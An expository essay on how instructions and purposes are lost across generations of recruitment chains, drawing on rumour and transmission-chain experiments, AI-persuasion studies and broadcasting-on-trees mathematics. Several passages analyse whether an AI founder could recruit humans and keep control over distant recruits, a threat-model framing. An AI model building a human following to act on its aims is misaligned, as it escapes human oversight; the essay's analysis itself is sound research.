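# Loss of Message Fidelity and Control in Multi-Generation Recruitment

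## Recruitment chains and what can be lost along them

A recruitment chain forms when someone persuades another person to join a cause and that person recruits others. Churches, political campaigns, direct-sales firms and volunteer groups have grown this way. So have some public-health surveys, in which researchers reach a hidden population by paying its members to bring in people they know. The method lets a small group reach people it could not have found by itself, but many members learn what the group wants from somebody who heard it second-hand.

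A woman who lives beside a littered river asks three friends to help clear it and to bring friends of their own. She tells them to come on Saturday, record every bag of rubbish, and stay off private land. She picks Saturday because the town lends her a truck only on that day. She hopes the record of bags will persuade the council to pay for bins, and the farmers along the bank tolerate the clean-ups because nobody has yet climbed their fences.

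She is the founder, who starts the chain and whose aims define success. A founder can also be an organisation or an AI. A link is one step in which a recruiter passes the message to a new recruit, and a recruit's generation is the number of links back to the founder. The three friends are therefore the first generation, and the people they bring are the second. Other fields count generations similarly. *A picture is worth a thousand words* (2016), a study of how content spread through a virtual world, defines a generation as the number of transmissions needed to reach a member from a single starting point, though it numbers the first level as zero.

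The founder hopes to keep message fidelity and control. Message fidelity is how closely a recruit's beliefs about the goal and the instructions match what the founder meant. Control is the founder's ability to get recruits to act as instructed, including when the instructions change. If the river floods and the founder postpones the clean-up by a week, the number of recruits who turn up on the new date shows how much control she has.

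### Three kinds of loss

A student in the third generation of recruits hears that the clean-up is "this weekend" and arrives on Sunday to an empty riverbank. He would gladly have come on Saturday, but somebody between him and the founder left out the day, so he never received the full instruction.

A man in the second generation knows all three instructions and could recite the reasons for them. He has come with his running club, which wants to beat the other groups. The club records every bag, as asked, but only half-fills each one to record more. Nobody has broken a rule, but the purpose of the instructions has been lost, and the council gets a worthless count.

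Another recruit cares about the river as much as the founder does and knows the instruction to stay off private land. She disobeys it when she sees a heap of tyres behind a farmer's fence and climbs over to fetch them.

Repeating the instructions would have changed only the student's behavior. Distinguishing the three losses is useful in practice because they need different remedies, even though all three look alike to someone who sees only that the clean-up went wrong.

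Van Meter and Van Horn (1975) drew a similar distinction in *The Policy Implementation Process*, which asks why policies fail between the legislature and the local offices that carry them out. They separated whether officials understand a policy, whether they accept or reject its goals, and how strongly they feel about those goals. Opposition can lead to open refusal or, more often, quiet evasion. In one case, a 1965 US law gave money to schools for disadvantaged children. At least one state defined disadvantaged pupils as those who lacked skills in art, music and physical education, tested its pupils, found nearly all of them disadvantaged, and spent the money on those subjects. The state complied when the federal government rewrote the rules, which suggests that the problem was mostly how officials had understood the instruction. An example of resistance comes from the Cuban missile crisis,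 when President Kennedy ordered the navy to draw its blockade closer to the island. The navy resisted, and Kennedy had to let one or more Soviet ships through.

One loss can also cause another. Van Meter and Van Horn note that people may screen out a clear message when it contradicts something they cherish, so a disagreement over purpose can look like a failure of understanding. They also describe a cause of failure separate from the three losses: the local office may lack the staff, money or time to comply. Similarly, a river recruit may have no way of getting there on Saturday. Distance from the founder does not cause this problem, since one of her own friends might also lack a car, but anyone who counts absences as disobedience will wrongly include this one.

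In *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, Shattuck studied how much can be lost across a single link, using four US Army battalions. Each battalion commander wrote a full order, with a statement of intent, for four company commanders. Shattuck then invented two situations that the plan had not covered, asked each battalion commander what the subordinates should do, and compared the answers with what the company commanders chose. The battalion commanders judged that the choices matched their intent in 17 of 32 cases. Three of those matches were coincidences, and in three more the choice differed substantially from what the commander had wanted. Excluding these six leaves 11 of 32.

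These were professionals at the first link of the chain, with written orders and a week to study them. But guessing what a commander would want in a novel situation is much harder than remembering "Saturday", and 16 company commanders make a small sample. An AI founder might draft a clearer order, but the commanders who chose wrongly had generally not referred to the statement of intent at all, so better wording would not have helped them.

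Sharing a purpose is different from doing as asked, and experiments with AI persuaders now support the distinction. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk with British adults about real petitions, then recorded both their opinions and whether they signed with a name and email address. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the conversation that moved opinion most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, with correlations of 0.05 across 15 versions and 0.18 across eight. Supplying facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective way to get signatures. Eight or 15 points are few for a correlation, and signing a petition takes little effort, so a modest connection could have gone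 unnoticed. Even so, a founder should not assume that recruits who agree with her will do what she asks.

Drift is a change in a movement's message or conduct that builds up over generations without anyone deciding on it, as when "record every bag" becomes "keep a rough count" and then lapses. A schism is a split in which some members leave or form a rival group under their own leaders. It can happen even when everyone involved understands the founder perfectly, for example if the running club announces its own Sunday clean-up with its own organiser.

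### Why later generations matter

Suppose everyone recruits three people. The founder then has 3 recruits in the first generation, 9 in the second and 27 in the third, or 39 in all. The third generation makes up 69% of the total, and 36 of the 39 recruits heard about the clean-up from someone other than the founder. If she rings her three friends on Friday night to make sure they have everything right, she has checked with 8% of the recruits.

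The branching number is the average number of new people each recruit brings in, here three. When it is lower, the founder directly recruits a larger share of the total. At two recruits each, the third generation makes up 8 of 14 recruits, or 57%. At one each, it makes up a third, and people other than the founder still bring in two thirds of all recruits.

Surveys of hidden populations usually give each participant up to three coupons to pass on to potential recruits. According to *Consistency for the tree bootstrap in respondent-driven sampling*, a paper on the statistics of such surveys, three is enough to keep recruitment going when some people recruit nobody, and few enough to encourage many successive waves instead of a few large ones. Not every coupon produces a recruit, however. In a survey of men who have sex with men in Moscow, described in *Comparison of Respondent Driven Sampling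 Estimators to Determine HIV Prevalence*, 3,997 coupons yielded 1,429 recruits. At three coupons per person, that is about 1.1 recruits each.

Although branching was slow, many of those recruits were far from the start. One of the 14 initial participants set off a tree that reached 31 waves and 1,048 people. If nobody in it handed out more than three coupons, the first three waves held at most 39 people, so at least 1,009 joined after the third wave. A founder whose recruitment spread this way would have to worry about the tenth and twentieth links as well as the third.

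The average number of people each participant recruits can understate how fast a chain grew. *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010) describes how an MIT team won a contest to find ten weather balloons placed around the United States. The team promised money to finders and to the people who had recruited them, and signed up almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours. Leaving out those who neither had a recruiter nor recruited anyone, the average participant recruited only 0.93 others. The 3, 9, 27 tree has almost the same average even though it triples with each generation, since its 39 recruits brought in 36 people, or 0.92 each. Any tree that has stopped growing will average less than one because its last generation recruits nobody, so an average below one does not show that the chain was dying out. To measure how fast a chain is growing, one has to count only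 those who have had their chance to recruit.

Other figures from the balloon hunt show that tripling cannot be the norm. About 56% of participants recruited nobody, so those who did recruit brought in about two people each. The deepest tree had 14 levels. If it had tripled at every step, it would have held more than two million people, but the largest tree in the contest held 602.

In some campaigns, later generations also contribute few recruits. Climate CoLab, an online platform where people propose responses to climate change, offered a prize that rewarded members for passing a link along. *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles* (2019) reports that existing members or staff directly recruited 309 of the 351 new people who joined, while other newcomers recruited only 42, or 12%. The pattern is even stronger in online sharing. *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues,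 2016) reports that over 99% of cascades, the trails of reposts that follow a piece of content, end within one generation. Most founders will therefore never have a third generation of recruits over whom they could lose control. The problem affects the few whose recruitment succeeds, and those cases matter most if the founder is dangerous.

### Chain, tree and direct contact

The same 39 recruits can be connected to the founder in very different ways. In a pure chain, each person recruits exactly one other, and an instruction reaches the last recruit after 39 retellings. In a tree, the founder and each recruit bring in several people, so all 39 fit within three generations. In a third arrangement, recruits still bring in their friends, but the founder also has direct contact with every recruit, meaning communication that does not pass through the recruiter.

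| Arrangement of 39 recruits | People the founder speaks to | Links an instruction crosses, on average | Links to the furthest recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure chain | 1 | 20 | 39 |
| Tree, three recruits each | 3 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Tree with direct contact | 39 | 1 | 1 |

Real movements mix these forms. Goel and colleagues examined about a billion postings on Twitter and found that popular items spread by every combination of large broadcasts and person-to-person sharing. The size of the largest broadcast accounted for much of an item's popularity. They placed each cascade on a scale between the two forms by measuring the average distance between all pairs of people in it. They preferred this to the average distance from the source, which can be high when an item travels down a long path and one distant person then broadcasts it to a crowd. That case is a concern for a founder, because a recruit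 many links away is then speaking to most of the movement. The average distance from the founder is therefore more useful here. Reposting a link on Twitter also copies it exactly, whereas in recruitment an instruction like "come on Saturday" can change as people pass it on from memory.

A group message on Friday evening would have brought the student to the river on the right day. It would have had less effect on the running club or the woman at the fence, because they already knew what the founder wanted. Direct contact most easily corrects a lack of information. It also requires the founder to know who the later recruits are, and the friend who brought a recruit may be the only person with his telephone number.

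### The question about AI

There is good evidence that an AI could win over a first generation of recruits. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The models shifted political opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 more than professional canvassers. They also raised more money for a charity than canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for it.

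The models persuaded people through speed and volume, which a founder's human recruits cannot reproduce when they pass the message on. The models wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it made only about 12 claims and lost its lead over debaters who had trained against it. A recruit talking to the next person works at human speed and with whatever she remembers of the 37 claims. Ordinary people in the same experiments moved strangers' opinions by 4.7 points, compared with about 13 for the AI. A recruit may do better with friends who trust her, and Hackenburg and colleagues allow that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows. But her friends would then be following her rather than the founder, and would act on her version of the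 message.

The founder's influence also fades with time. When the researchers followed up 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had nearly disappeared, so the AI's was still slightly larger. A recruit who waits half a year before recruiting anyone else may have lost most of their conviction by then. It is not yet known whether repeated conversations would sustain it.

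All these measurements cover only the person in the conversation, not the people whom that person later talks to. A system that persuades one person well may still lose everyone whom that person recruits. An AI might avoid this problem by writing to later recruits itself or by hiring them. If it relies on its recruits to bring in others, as most human founders have had to, researchers need to measure how many people in the second and third generations would still know what it wanted, want it too, and do it.

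## How a message changes when people retell it

Psychologists measure how much of a message reaches later listeners by passing it down a line of people and recording every version. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett made this method famous in his 1932 book *Remembering*. He first asked individuals to recall the same material repeatedly. In *Experiments on Remembering*, a chapter of that book, he explains that several influences on one person's memory had turned out to be social, so he began passing material between people, giving each participant only the previous person's version. British participants gradually reshaped a Native American story until it fitted their own culture. Dallinger's *Bartlett (1932), stories*, a short account of the experiments, treats this shift towards the reteller's culture as his central result.

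Researchers now call this design a transmission chain. Because they keep every version, they can find the link where a detail disappeared. Some have built chains of language models, as in *Lost Before Translation* (2026).

The American psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman used chains of people to study wartime rumours. They reported their main results in a 1945 paper, which Schramm (1960) reprinted in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*, and published a book on the subject in 1947. Someone described a picture, in about twenty details, to a volunteer who could not see it. The volunteer repeated the description to a second person, who repeated it to a third, and so on through six or seven people. Across 11 experiments, about 70% of the details disappeared within five or six tellings, although each person repeated the description almost immediately after hearing it.

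Allport and Postman called this shortening "levelling". Messages shortened fastest at first, then more slowly because people can repeat a short statement by rote. In "sharpening", the remaining details become more prominent. In one chain, every listener passed on the phrase about a man "remonstrating" with a boy, apparently because the word was unusual. Retelling could also multiply emphasised items, turning one man in a picture into four.

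Assimilation is the reshaping of a message to fit what the teller expects or cares about. Tellers changed kilometres on a signpost to miles, and explosives in an ambulance to medical supplies. One picture showed a white man holding a razor while he argued with a Black man. In more than half of the experiments with that picture, tellers ended up placing the razor in the Black man's hand. When the volunteers were police officers, their story came to centre on the policeman.

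The founder of the river clean-up has given her friends three short instructions and a reason for each. "Come on Saturday" is short enough for people to repeat word for word, but they could easily leave out the reason for it (the town's truck). The rule about private land could be lost because most people would expect a clean-up to go wherever the rubbish is, so a reteller who half remembers the rule has nothing to remind her of it. Allport and Postman also found that opening labels, such as "this is a battle scene", tended to last to the end of the chain. It may therefore help a founder to begin with the rule she most needs people to keep.

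### Conversations about triclosan

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, had people talk freely, which is closer to how they normally pass on messages than reciting them under instructions to be accurate. They ran 15 chains and analysed up to ten people in each. The first person spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety is disputed. The experimenters then shut down the computer, and the first person discussed triclosan with a second for as long as they liked. The second person talked to a third, and so on. Only one participant had heard of triclosan before.

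The researchers identified 61 separate units of information in the transcripts, such as a possible link to heart disease in mice. In a chain they describe as typical, the first reader mentioned 30 units. The next speaker repeated 13 of them, and only 3 reached the end, all distorted. People along the chain also added 7 new units, 2 of which reached the end.

Across all the chains, losses were heaviest at the first two positions. After that, each remaining unit of information had about a one in five chance of being lost at each link. Side effects, personal anecdotes and the other categories were lost at similar rates, so there was no sign that people preserved the more important kinds of information better. However, a modest difference could easily go undetected with fifteen chains.

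The messages in different chains also became less alike as they were retold. The researchers measured this by calculating what share of the units in one chain's message was missing from another chain's message at the same position. If one speaker mentions ten units and her counterpart mentions only four of those, the difference is 0.6. The average difference rose from 0.53 at the first position to 0.87 at the tenth. Even at the first position, where every speaker had read the same six articles, about half of what one speaker mentioned was missing from what another said. A founder's direct recruits would probably tell different versions as soon as they began recruiting, although those versions would not necessarily contradict each other.

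To measure the attitude each message conveyed, Moussaïd and colleagues then classed every sentence as negative, positive or neutral about triclosan. Both negative and positive sentences dwindled, but the positive ones disappeared faster. Their fitted curves imply that about 24% of the negative statements and 11% of the positive ones remained by the tenth position.

Two filtering coefficients, one for positive statements and one for negative, describe what each person did to the message. Each is the number of statements of that kind the person passed on, divided by the number she received. Someone who hears ten positive and ten negative statements, and passes on four positive and eight negative, has coefficients of 0.4 and 0.8. A coefficient above 1 means that the person added statements of that kind.

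On average the negative coefficient was higher, though some people showed the opposite pattern. Those who were more worried about triclosan tended to lean further towards alarm, but the correlation was only 0.25. The researchers measured this worry after the conversations, so what people had just heard could have partly caused it. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* (Popovic, Bentele and colleagues, 2020) largely removed this doubt by measuring concern before anyone read the articles. That concern had a correlation of 0.29 with how negative a message the person then wrote.

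Messages changed listeners too. Moussaïd and colleagues described the change with an equation:

new concern = old concern + *s* × (signal − old concern)

A listener's concern runs from 0 to 1. The signal is the number of negative statements she hears divided by the total number of negative and positive statements. The influence factor *s* is the share of the gap between her concern and the signal that she closes, and it was 0.45 in the experiment. If a listener with a concern of 0.30 hears eight negative statements and two positive ones, the signal is 0.80 and the gap is 0.50. Her concern rises by 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.225, to 0.525. She then filters the message according to her new level of concern and passes it on.

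The line that the researchers fitted to their results had a slope of 0.45 but was 0.14 lower than the equation predicts, which would leave this listener at 0.385. Part of the discrepancy may come from the questionnaires, because the one before the conversation asked about chemicals in food and cosmetics in general. Popovic and colleagues found a similar slope of 0.43 among people in an ordinary state, but only 0.23 among people who had just taken a stressful test of public speaking and mental arithmetic.

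Moussaïd and colleagues combined filtering and influence in a computer simulation. When everyone in a chain began with the same strong leaning, a balanced message drifted towards that leaning until it no longer changed anyone's mind. This matters for recruitment because people mostly recruit their friends, who tend to think as they do. After enough links, a recruit may hear little more than what his circle already believed. This does no harm if the founder's aims suit the circle, but it is a serious problem if he needs people to do something they would not have thought of themselves.

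### Loss without forgetting

Poor memory explains only part of the loss. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) gave online workers 16 abstracts of medical papers, each about 2,000 characters long, to read and shorten. They ran eight chains for each abstract. In each chain, one worker cut the abstract to 1,000 characters, the next cut that version to 500, and others cut it to 250, 125 and finally 64.

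Cutting a text to 64 characters loses information even in a single step. The researchers therefore had other workers write summaries of each length directly from the original. The difference between these controls and the chain summaries shows how much information is lost by summarizing someone else's version instead of the original.

Retelling damaged the papers' conclusions most. Chain summaries represented them correctly about 25 percentage points less often than controls of the same length did. Less important facts were preserved better. At 64 characters, details about the research participants made up 29% of the fully preserved facts in the chains and 14% in the controls, while conclusions made up 4% in the chains and 13% in the controls. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers had a lower risk of death after adjustment for smoking, but the last summary in one of its chains contradicted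 this.

Allport and Postman's opening labels, which lasted well, were simple statements such as "this is a battle scene". The coffee finding was the main point and fared worst. It connects several facts and depends on a qualification, so a reteller who drops the qualification misstates the finding. An instruction with a condition attached, such as "stay off the farms unless the owner has agreed", is more like the coffee finding.

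Wording also lasted better than meaning. As the chain went on, key phrases became more likely to survive the next step, while facts became less likely to. Third-generation recruits may therefore use a founder's vocabulary without knowing what she meant by it, and an evaluator who checks only for familiar phrases will overestimate message fidelity. Keeping the original wording still helped somewhat. When Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared summaries of similar accuracy, those that kept more of the original key phrases lost less at later steps.

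The quality of the early version made a large difference. Workers who received the best summary from the previous step preserved most kinds of fact at least as well as workers who had the original, presumably because a clear short text is easier to summarise than a page of medical jargon. They still preserved the conclusion less well. Workers who received the worst summary lost or distorted much more. In *Serial reproduction of traumatic events*, 216 students retold newspaper reports in chains of four, and the results again depended heavily on how accurately the first person recalled the text. The river founder's Friday night calls to her three friends reach only 8% of the recruits, and everything the other 92% hear is passed on from those three.

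### What survives best

Emotional tone survives retelling unusually well. Breithaupt and colleagues (2018), in *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game*, had 2,389 participants retell stories over several rounds. They preserved how surprising a story was, even when they dropped or changed the event that had made it surprising. The conference abstract *The Emotional Rewards of Narratives* describes a later project with 12,840 participants and 19,086 retellings. Happiness, sadness and embarrassment also survived well in that project, while the coherence of the stories and the reasons behind events deteriorated.

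People often tell stories like those for their emotional effect, which is not why they pass on a meeting time. But the triclosan conversations were about factual claims, and the attitude outlasted the details there too. Knowledge at Wharton's *From Facts to Fake News* describes research by Shiri Melumad that found a similar pattern in news, in which retellers further from the source select among the facts and offer their own opinions.

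Qualifications are lost much more easily. For *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) ran online experiments with more than 5,000 people. Some listened to a forecast about house prices or a retailer's revenue and recorded a voice message passing it on. They had a chance of a $20 bonus if their message changed listeners' beliefs as the original did. The forecasts predicted a rise or a fall, and the speaker sounded reliable or unreliable. Other participants heard either the original or a retold version and reported what they believed.

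Switching the forecast from a fall to a rise moved people's belief about what it predicted by 1.37 standard deviations when they heard the original and by 0.88 when they heard it retold once, a loss of 34%. The corresponding figures for how reliable the forecast seemed were 1.18 and 0.12, a loss of 91%. The ratio between the two losses varies with how the researchers pay participants, and the 2026 version of their paper, *The transmission of reliable and unreliable information*, puts the loss of information about reliability at more than twice the loss of information about the claim.

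If recruitment works in the same way, third-generation recruits could care about the river as much as the founder does but know very little of what she asked for. This is worse for her than if they had also lost their enthusiasm and stayed at home. Enthusiastic recruits turn up and do whatever seems helpful, which might include climbing a farmer's fence without knowing there was a rule against it.

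The same would apply to an AI's human recruits, since the later links in the chain run between people regardless of who started it. An AI could still spread alarm or enthusiasm through many retellings, but if it needed distant recruits to do a particular thing on a particular day, and to refrain from doing others, the necessary details would be among the first lost.

### Questions, reminders and the original message

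Allport and Postman thought that people would retell a story more accurately if listeners could question the person telling it, which their experiments did not allow. They listed several other differences between their experiments and everyday rumour, and believed that all of these made the laboratory versions more accurate.

The triclosan participants could ask any questions they liked, and most of the information was still lost, though conversation may have slowed the loss. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) ran 14 chains in which people wrote messages about nuclear power or food additives and could not ask questions. Between 35% and 37% of statements were lost at each link, compared with about 20% in the later triclosan conversations. This is weak evidence about the effect of questions because the topics and counting methods differed. A proper test would send the same message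 through chains with and without questions.

Listeners can recover missing information through questions only if they think to ask about it. A new recruit who has never heard of the trouble with the farmers has no reason to ask about fences. Graeber and colleagues found that in a large collection of everyday British conversations, people almost never asked outright how reliable information was. When a question hinted at reliability, the answer was more likely to address it.

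Prompting the speaker worked better. People in the forecasting experiments could still recall how reliable the forecast was when asked, and they considered its reliability as important to pass on as the prediction itself, but it did not come to mind while they were talking. When the researchers displayed a reminder on the recording screen to mention both, the gap between the two kinds of loss disappeared. The river founder could get some of the same benefit by giving each friend a card that says "day, bags, fences". However, the experiment covered only one link, and a card helps later generations only if people keep handing it on.

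A founder could also show later recruits the original message. Jagiello and Hills tested this by splitting each chain at the sixth person. In one branch the sixth person read only the previous message, and in the other the sixth person also read the balanced articles that had started the chain. Those who read the articles distorted 20% of statements, while those who did not distorted 61%. But in the chains about nuclear power, where messages had become steadily more negative, the articles did not return negativity to its starting level. People who read them were not significantly less negative than those who had not, though a test with only seven chains on the topic could have missed a moderate improvement. Direct contact from a founder may therefore restore the facts more easily than it changes an attitude that a recruit has picked up from friends.

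### How closely the experiments resemble recruitment

The experiments differ a good deal among themselves, which helps in judging how far their results extend.

| Study | People in each chain | Medium | Could listeners ask questions? | Reason to be accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allport and Postman | 6 or 7 | Speech | No | Instructions, usually with an audience |
| Moussaïd and colleagues | Up to 10 | Conversation | Yes | None beyond a flat fee |
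| Jagiello and Hills | 8 | Writing | No | None beyond a prize draw for taking part |
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | 5 | Writing | No | Quality checks |
| Graeber and colleagues | 1 | Voice message | No | Chance of a $20 bonus |

Information was lost in all of these experiments, whether or not questions were allowed, and even when people could earn money for accuracy. Any single artificial feature is therefore unlikely to explain the result. But the participants never had to act on what they heard. A recruit who is going to give up her Saturday has good reason to get the day right, and she can call the friend who invited her if she is unsure. Real recruits also tend to hear about a cause several times, often from more than one person, and can notice when two versions differ.

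Personal involvement can also reduce accuracy. Allport and Postman thought the most important difference between their experiments and real rumour was that their volunteers had few fears or wishes at stake and were only trying to be accurate. The long gap between hearing and telling in ordinary life should add more errors. But people gave about twice as many details when nobody was watching, so the 70% loss may be too high an estimate for a private conversation between friends.

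Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, planted a rumour in a real setting and followed it as it spread. They found no distortion at all, although laboratory chain experiments had led them to expect it. The two results may be compatible, because a rumour is usually a single short claim, and Allport and Postman had concluded that short claims survive retelling. If so, a founder can expect a slogan or a date to be passed on accurately, but should worry about anything that takes a paragraph to explain. However, this is only one experiment, and people in a real community can check a rumour with each other, which people in a chain cannot do.

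The largest difference is probably the use of written copies. A flyer, a forwarded message or a printed coupon like those used in public-health surveys can pass through any number of recruiters without the date on it changing. Most human movements in the past relied much more on speech, so the chain experiments may describe them better than they describe a movement organised by phone. But a copy only helps those who read it. The company commanders in Shattuck's study had written orders and still seldom referred to the statement of intent.

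An AI founder could easily supply such a text. The 37 or so claims it might make in a conversation are less suited to retelling, since the typical triclosan chain lost more than half of the first speaker's 30 units at the next link. The AI would have to give its recruits something much shorter to repeat, and it is unclear whether a message short enough to survive would persuade anyone.

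## How copying errors add up over generations

If each link has a one in five chance of losing a detail, as in the later triclosan conversations, the loss may be tolerable over one link, but ten links would remove almost 90% of the content. A founder who wants the message to reach the tenth generation, or even the third, needs recruiters to repeat it far more accurately than people usually do in conversation.

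### Instructions that disappear

Suppose a recruiter who knows the rule about private land passes it on with probability *p*. A third-generation recruit learns the rule only if all three recruiters before them in the chain pass it on, which has probability *p* × *p* × *p*. For a recruit in generation *n*, the probability is *p*ⁿ.

If *p* is 0.9, 73% of the third generation know the rule, and if *p* is 0.7, only 34% do. By the tenth generation, the figures are 35% and 3%. For 90% of a generation to know the rule, *p* would have to be about 0.965 for the third generation and about 0.99 for the tenth.

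A message with several instructions is harder to pass on intact. If the day, the bags and the fences each have a 90% chance of being passed on correctly at each link, independently of the others, only 39% of third-generation recruits will know all three.

A founder may not notice the problem, because the number of recruits who know the rule can rise while their share falls. In the tree of 39 recruits, with *p* at 0.7, about two people in the first generation know the rule, four in the second and nine in the third. Over the same generations, the number who do not know it grows from about one to five to 18.

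### Instructions that reverse

Now suppose the river rises during the week, and the founder sends word through her recruits about whether Saturday's clean-up is on or off. Each recruiter passes on the wrong answer with probability *e*. Two reversals cancel out, so a recruit hears the right answer whenever the number of reversals on the way was even. After *n* links the probability of this is

(1 + (1 − 2*e*)ⁿ) / 2

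An example with *e* = 0.1 shows why. A link that reverses the answer 10% of the time is equivalent to one that copies it perfectly 80% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, since half of the tosses come out right. The chance that three links in a row copy perfectly is 0.8³, or 0.512. In the remaining 0.488 of cases, the recruit has the result of a coin toss, which is right half the time. The chance that the recruit has the right answer is therefore 0.512 + 0.244, or 0.756.

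| Links | Detail survives, *p* = 0.9 | Detail survives, *p* = 0.7 | Yes-or-no answer correct, *e* = 0.1 | Yes-or-no answer correct, *e* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 81% | 49% | 82% | 68% |
| 3 | 73% | 34% | 76% | 61% |
| 5 | 59% | 17% | 66% | 54% |
| 10 | 35% | 3% | 55% | 50% |

Accuracy in the yes-or-no columns never falls below 50%, but 50% is no better than guessing. A recruit whose answer is that unreliable may be worse off than someone who has heard nothing and so knows to ask whether the clean-up is on.

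### What an outsider could still work out

A reporter who doesn't know what the founder decided could interview every recruit in the tenth generation. Each recruit is close to guessing, but there are many of them and their errors partly cancel, so the reporter may be able to work out the founder's answer from their combined answers.

Evans, Kenyon and colleagues (2000), in *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model*, proved when this is possible. If each recruit brings in *b* others, the last generation taken together retains information about the founder's answer when

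*b*(1 − 2*e*)² > 1

"Retains information" means that the reporter's best guess stays better than a coin toss by some fixed margin, however many generations have passed. Below the threshold, the reporter's accuracy falls towards 50%. *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* (2022) traces the critical value to Kesten and Stigum's 1966 work on branching processes, which model how families grow or die out.

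With two recruits each and *e* = 0.1, the left-hand side is 2 × 0.64 = 1.28, so the information lasts. With *e* = 0.2, it is 2 × 0.36 = 0.72, and the information eventually vanishes. The threshold error rate is 14.6% for two recruits each, 21.1% for three, and 2.3% for a branching number of 1.1, roughly that of the Moscow survey.

The square in the formula comes from comparing a signal with noise. Generation *n* has *b*ⁿ members, and right answers outnumber wrong ones by *b*ⁿ(1 − 2*e*)ⁿ on average. If recruits made their mistakes independently, chance alone would produce an imbalance of about the square root of *b*ⁿ. The lead grows faster than this imbalance only if *b*(1 − 2*e*)² exceeds 1. Even then the reporter never becomes certain, because a mistake by one first-generation recruit misleads everyone below that recruit.

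When each person recruits two others and *e* = 0.1, the reporter is right at least 72% of the time at any depth, according to a lower bound that Evans and colleagues derived. A tenth-generation recruit, who has heard from only one person, is right 55% of the time. If everyone recruited 200 people instead of two, the reporter's task would become much easier, but the recruit would still be right 55% of the time. An investigator might therefore be able to reconstruct what a founder wanted from the followers' versions of the message, even if most of those followers could not carry it out.

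The reporter's most accurate method takes into account who recruited whom, but a simple count of the answers works up to the same error rate, which is 21.1% for three recruits each. Passing the answers back up the tree is less dependable. If each recruiter reports the answer that most of his three recruits gave, the result can be more accurate than a direct count in a tree of fixed depth with few errors. But Evans and colleagues note that this method eventually fails as generations are added once *e* reaches one in six, even if nobody makes a mistake on the way up. A founder who wants to know what distant recruits believe should poll them herself if she can, since each summary on the way up leaves out the minority's answers.

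The threshold is exact for yes-or-no messages but not always for messages with more possible values. Mossel and Peres point out in *Information flow on trees* that in some of those cases a simple count loses the founder's message, although the pattern of who recruited whom still holds some of it.

### Hearing it from more than one person

A recruit can get some of the reporter's advantage by listening to several people. If he hears from three sources at the ends of separate three-link chains, each wrong 24.4% of the time, he can believe the majority. He is then wrong only when exactly two of them are wrong (13.5% of the time) or all three are (1.5%), so his error rate drops to 15%.

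Redundancy is even more effective against omissions, because one informed source is enough. If three sources each have a 27% chance of not knowing about the fences, the chance that none of them knows is only 2%.

If everyone in a movement listened this way, errors could stop accumulating. Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy (2018), in *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs*, studied a network in which each person hears from three randomly chosen members of the previous generation and adopts the majority view. As long as *e* is below one in six and the generations are large enough, each member's belief stays more accurate than chance indefinitely. At *e* = 0.1, their equations imply that about 94% of every later generation would be right. At *e* = 0.2, three sources are too few, and accuracy still decays towards 50%.

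Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, did similar calculations for skills and customs, which a learner either picks up or does not. A cultural parent is their term for anyone a person learns from. If each learner has one parent, the share of people with the trait falls as *p*ⁿ and eventually reaches zero. If learners have several parents, drawn at random from the previous generation, the trait can last if *p* times the number of parents exceeds 1. With two parents, *p* must therefore be above 0.5.

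Hearing the rule from a second person helps much more than hearing it again from the same recruiter. If *p* is 0.7 and each recruit hears the rule twice from the same recruiter, 91% of those with an informed recruiter learn it, but only 39% of the tenth generation know it. If they hear it once each from two different people, the share settles at about 82%. This is because repetition can't help a recruit whose only recruiter never knew the rule.

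Recruits might also discover a rule for themselves, for example from a "keep out" sign on the farmer's fence. Enquist and colleagues found that this is seldom enough to preserve the rule in a single chain. With *p* at 0.9, keeping 90% of people informed would require 47% of those who had not learned the rule from someone else to discover it themselves. They also consider a *p* as high as 0.9 rare among humans.

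People seem to benefit from a second source. In *The advantage of multiple cultural parents in the cultural transmission of stories*, Eriksson and Coultas ran two experiments, using both speech and writing, in which participants received a story either twice from one person or once each from two people. The chains with two sources retained more. These experiments resemble recruitment more closely than the equations do, but they gave every participant two tellings, and a real recruit may have only one friend in the movement.

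The benefit also shrinks when sources share an ancestor. Suppose a recruit's three sources trace back to the same first-generation recruit and their chains separate after that. If the first-generation recruit got the answer wrong, most of the three sources probably did too.

| What the three chains have in common | Chance that the majority is wrong, *e* = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Only the founder | 15.0% |
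| The first link | 16.8% |
| The first two links | 19.8% |
| All three links | 24.4% |

In the bottom row, the recruit has in effect heard one person three times. Friends who joined together through the same recruiter are close to this case, and their agreement could make a recruit much more confident without making him more accurate.

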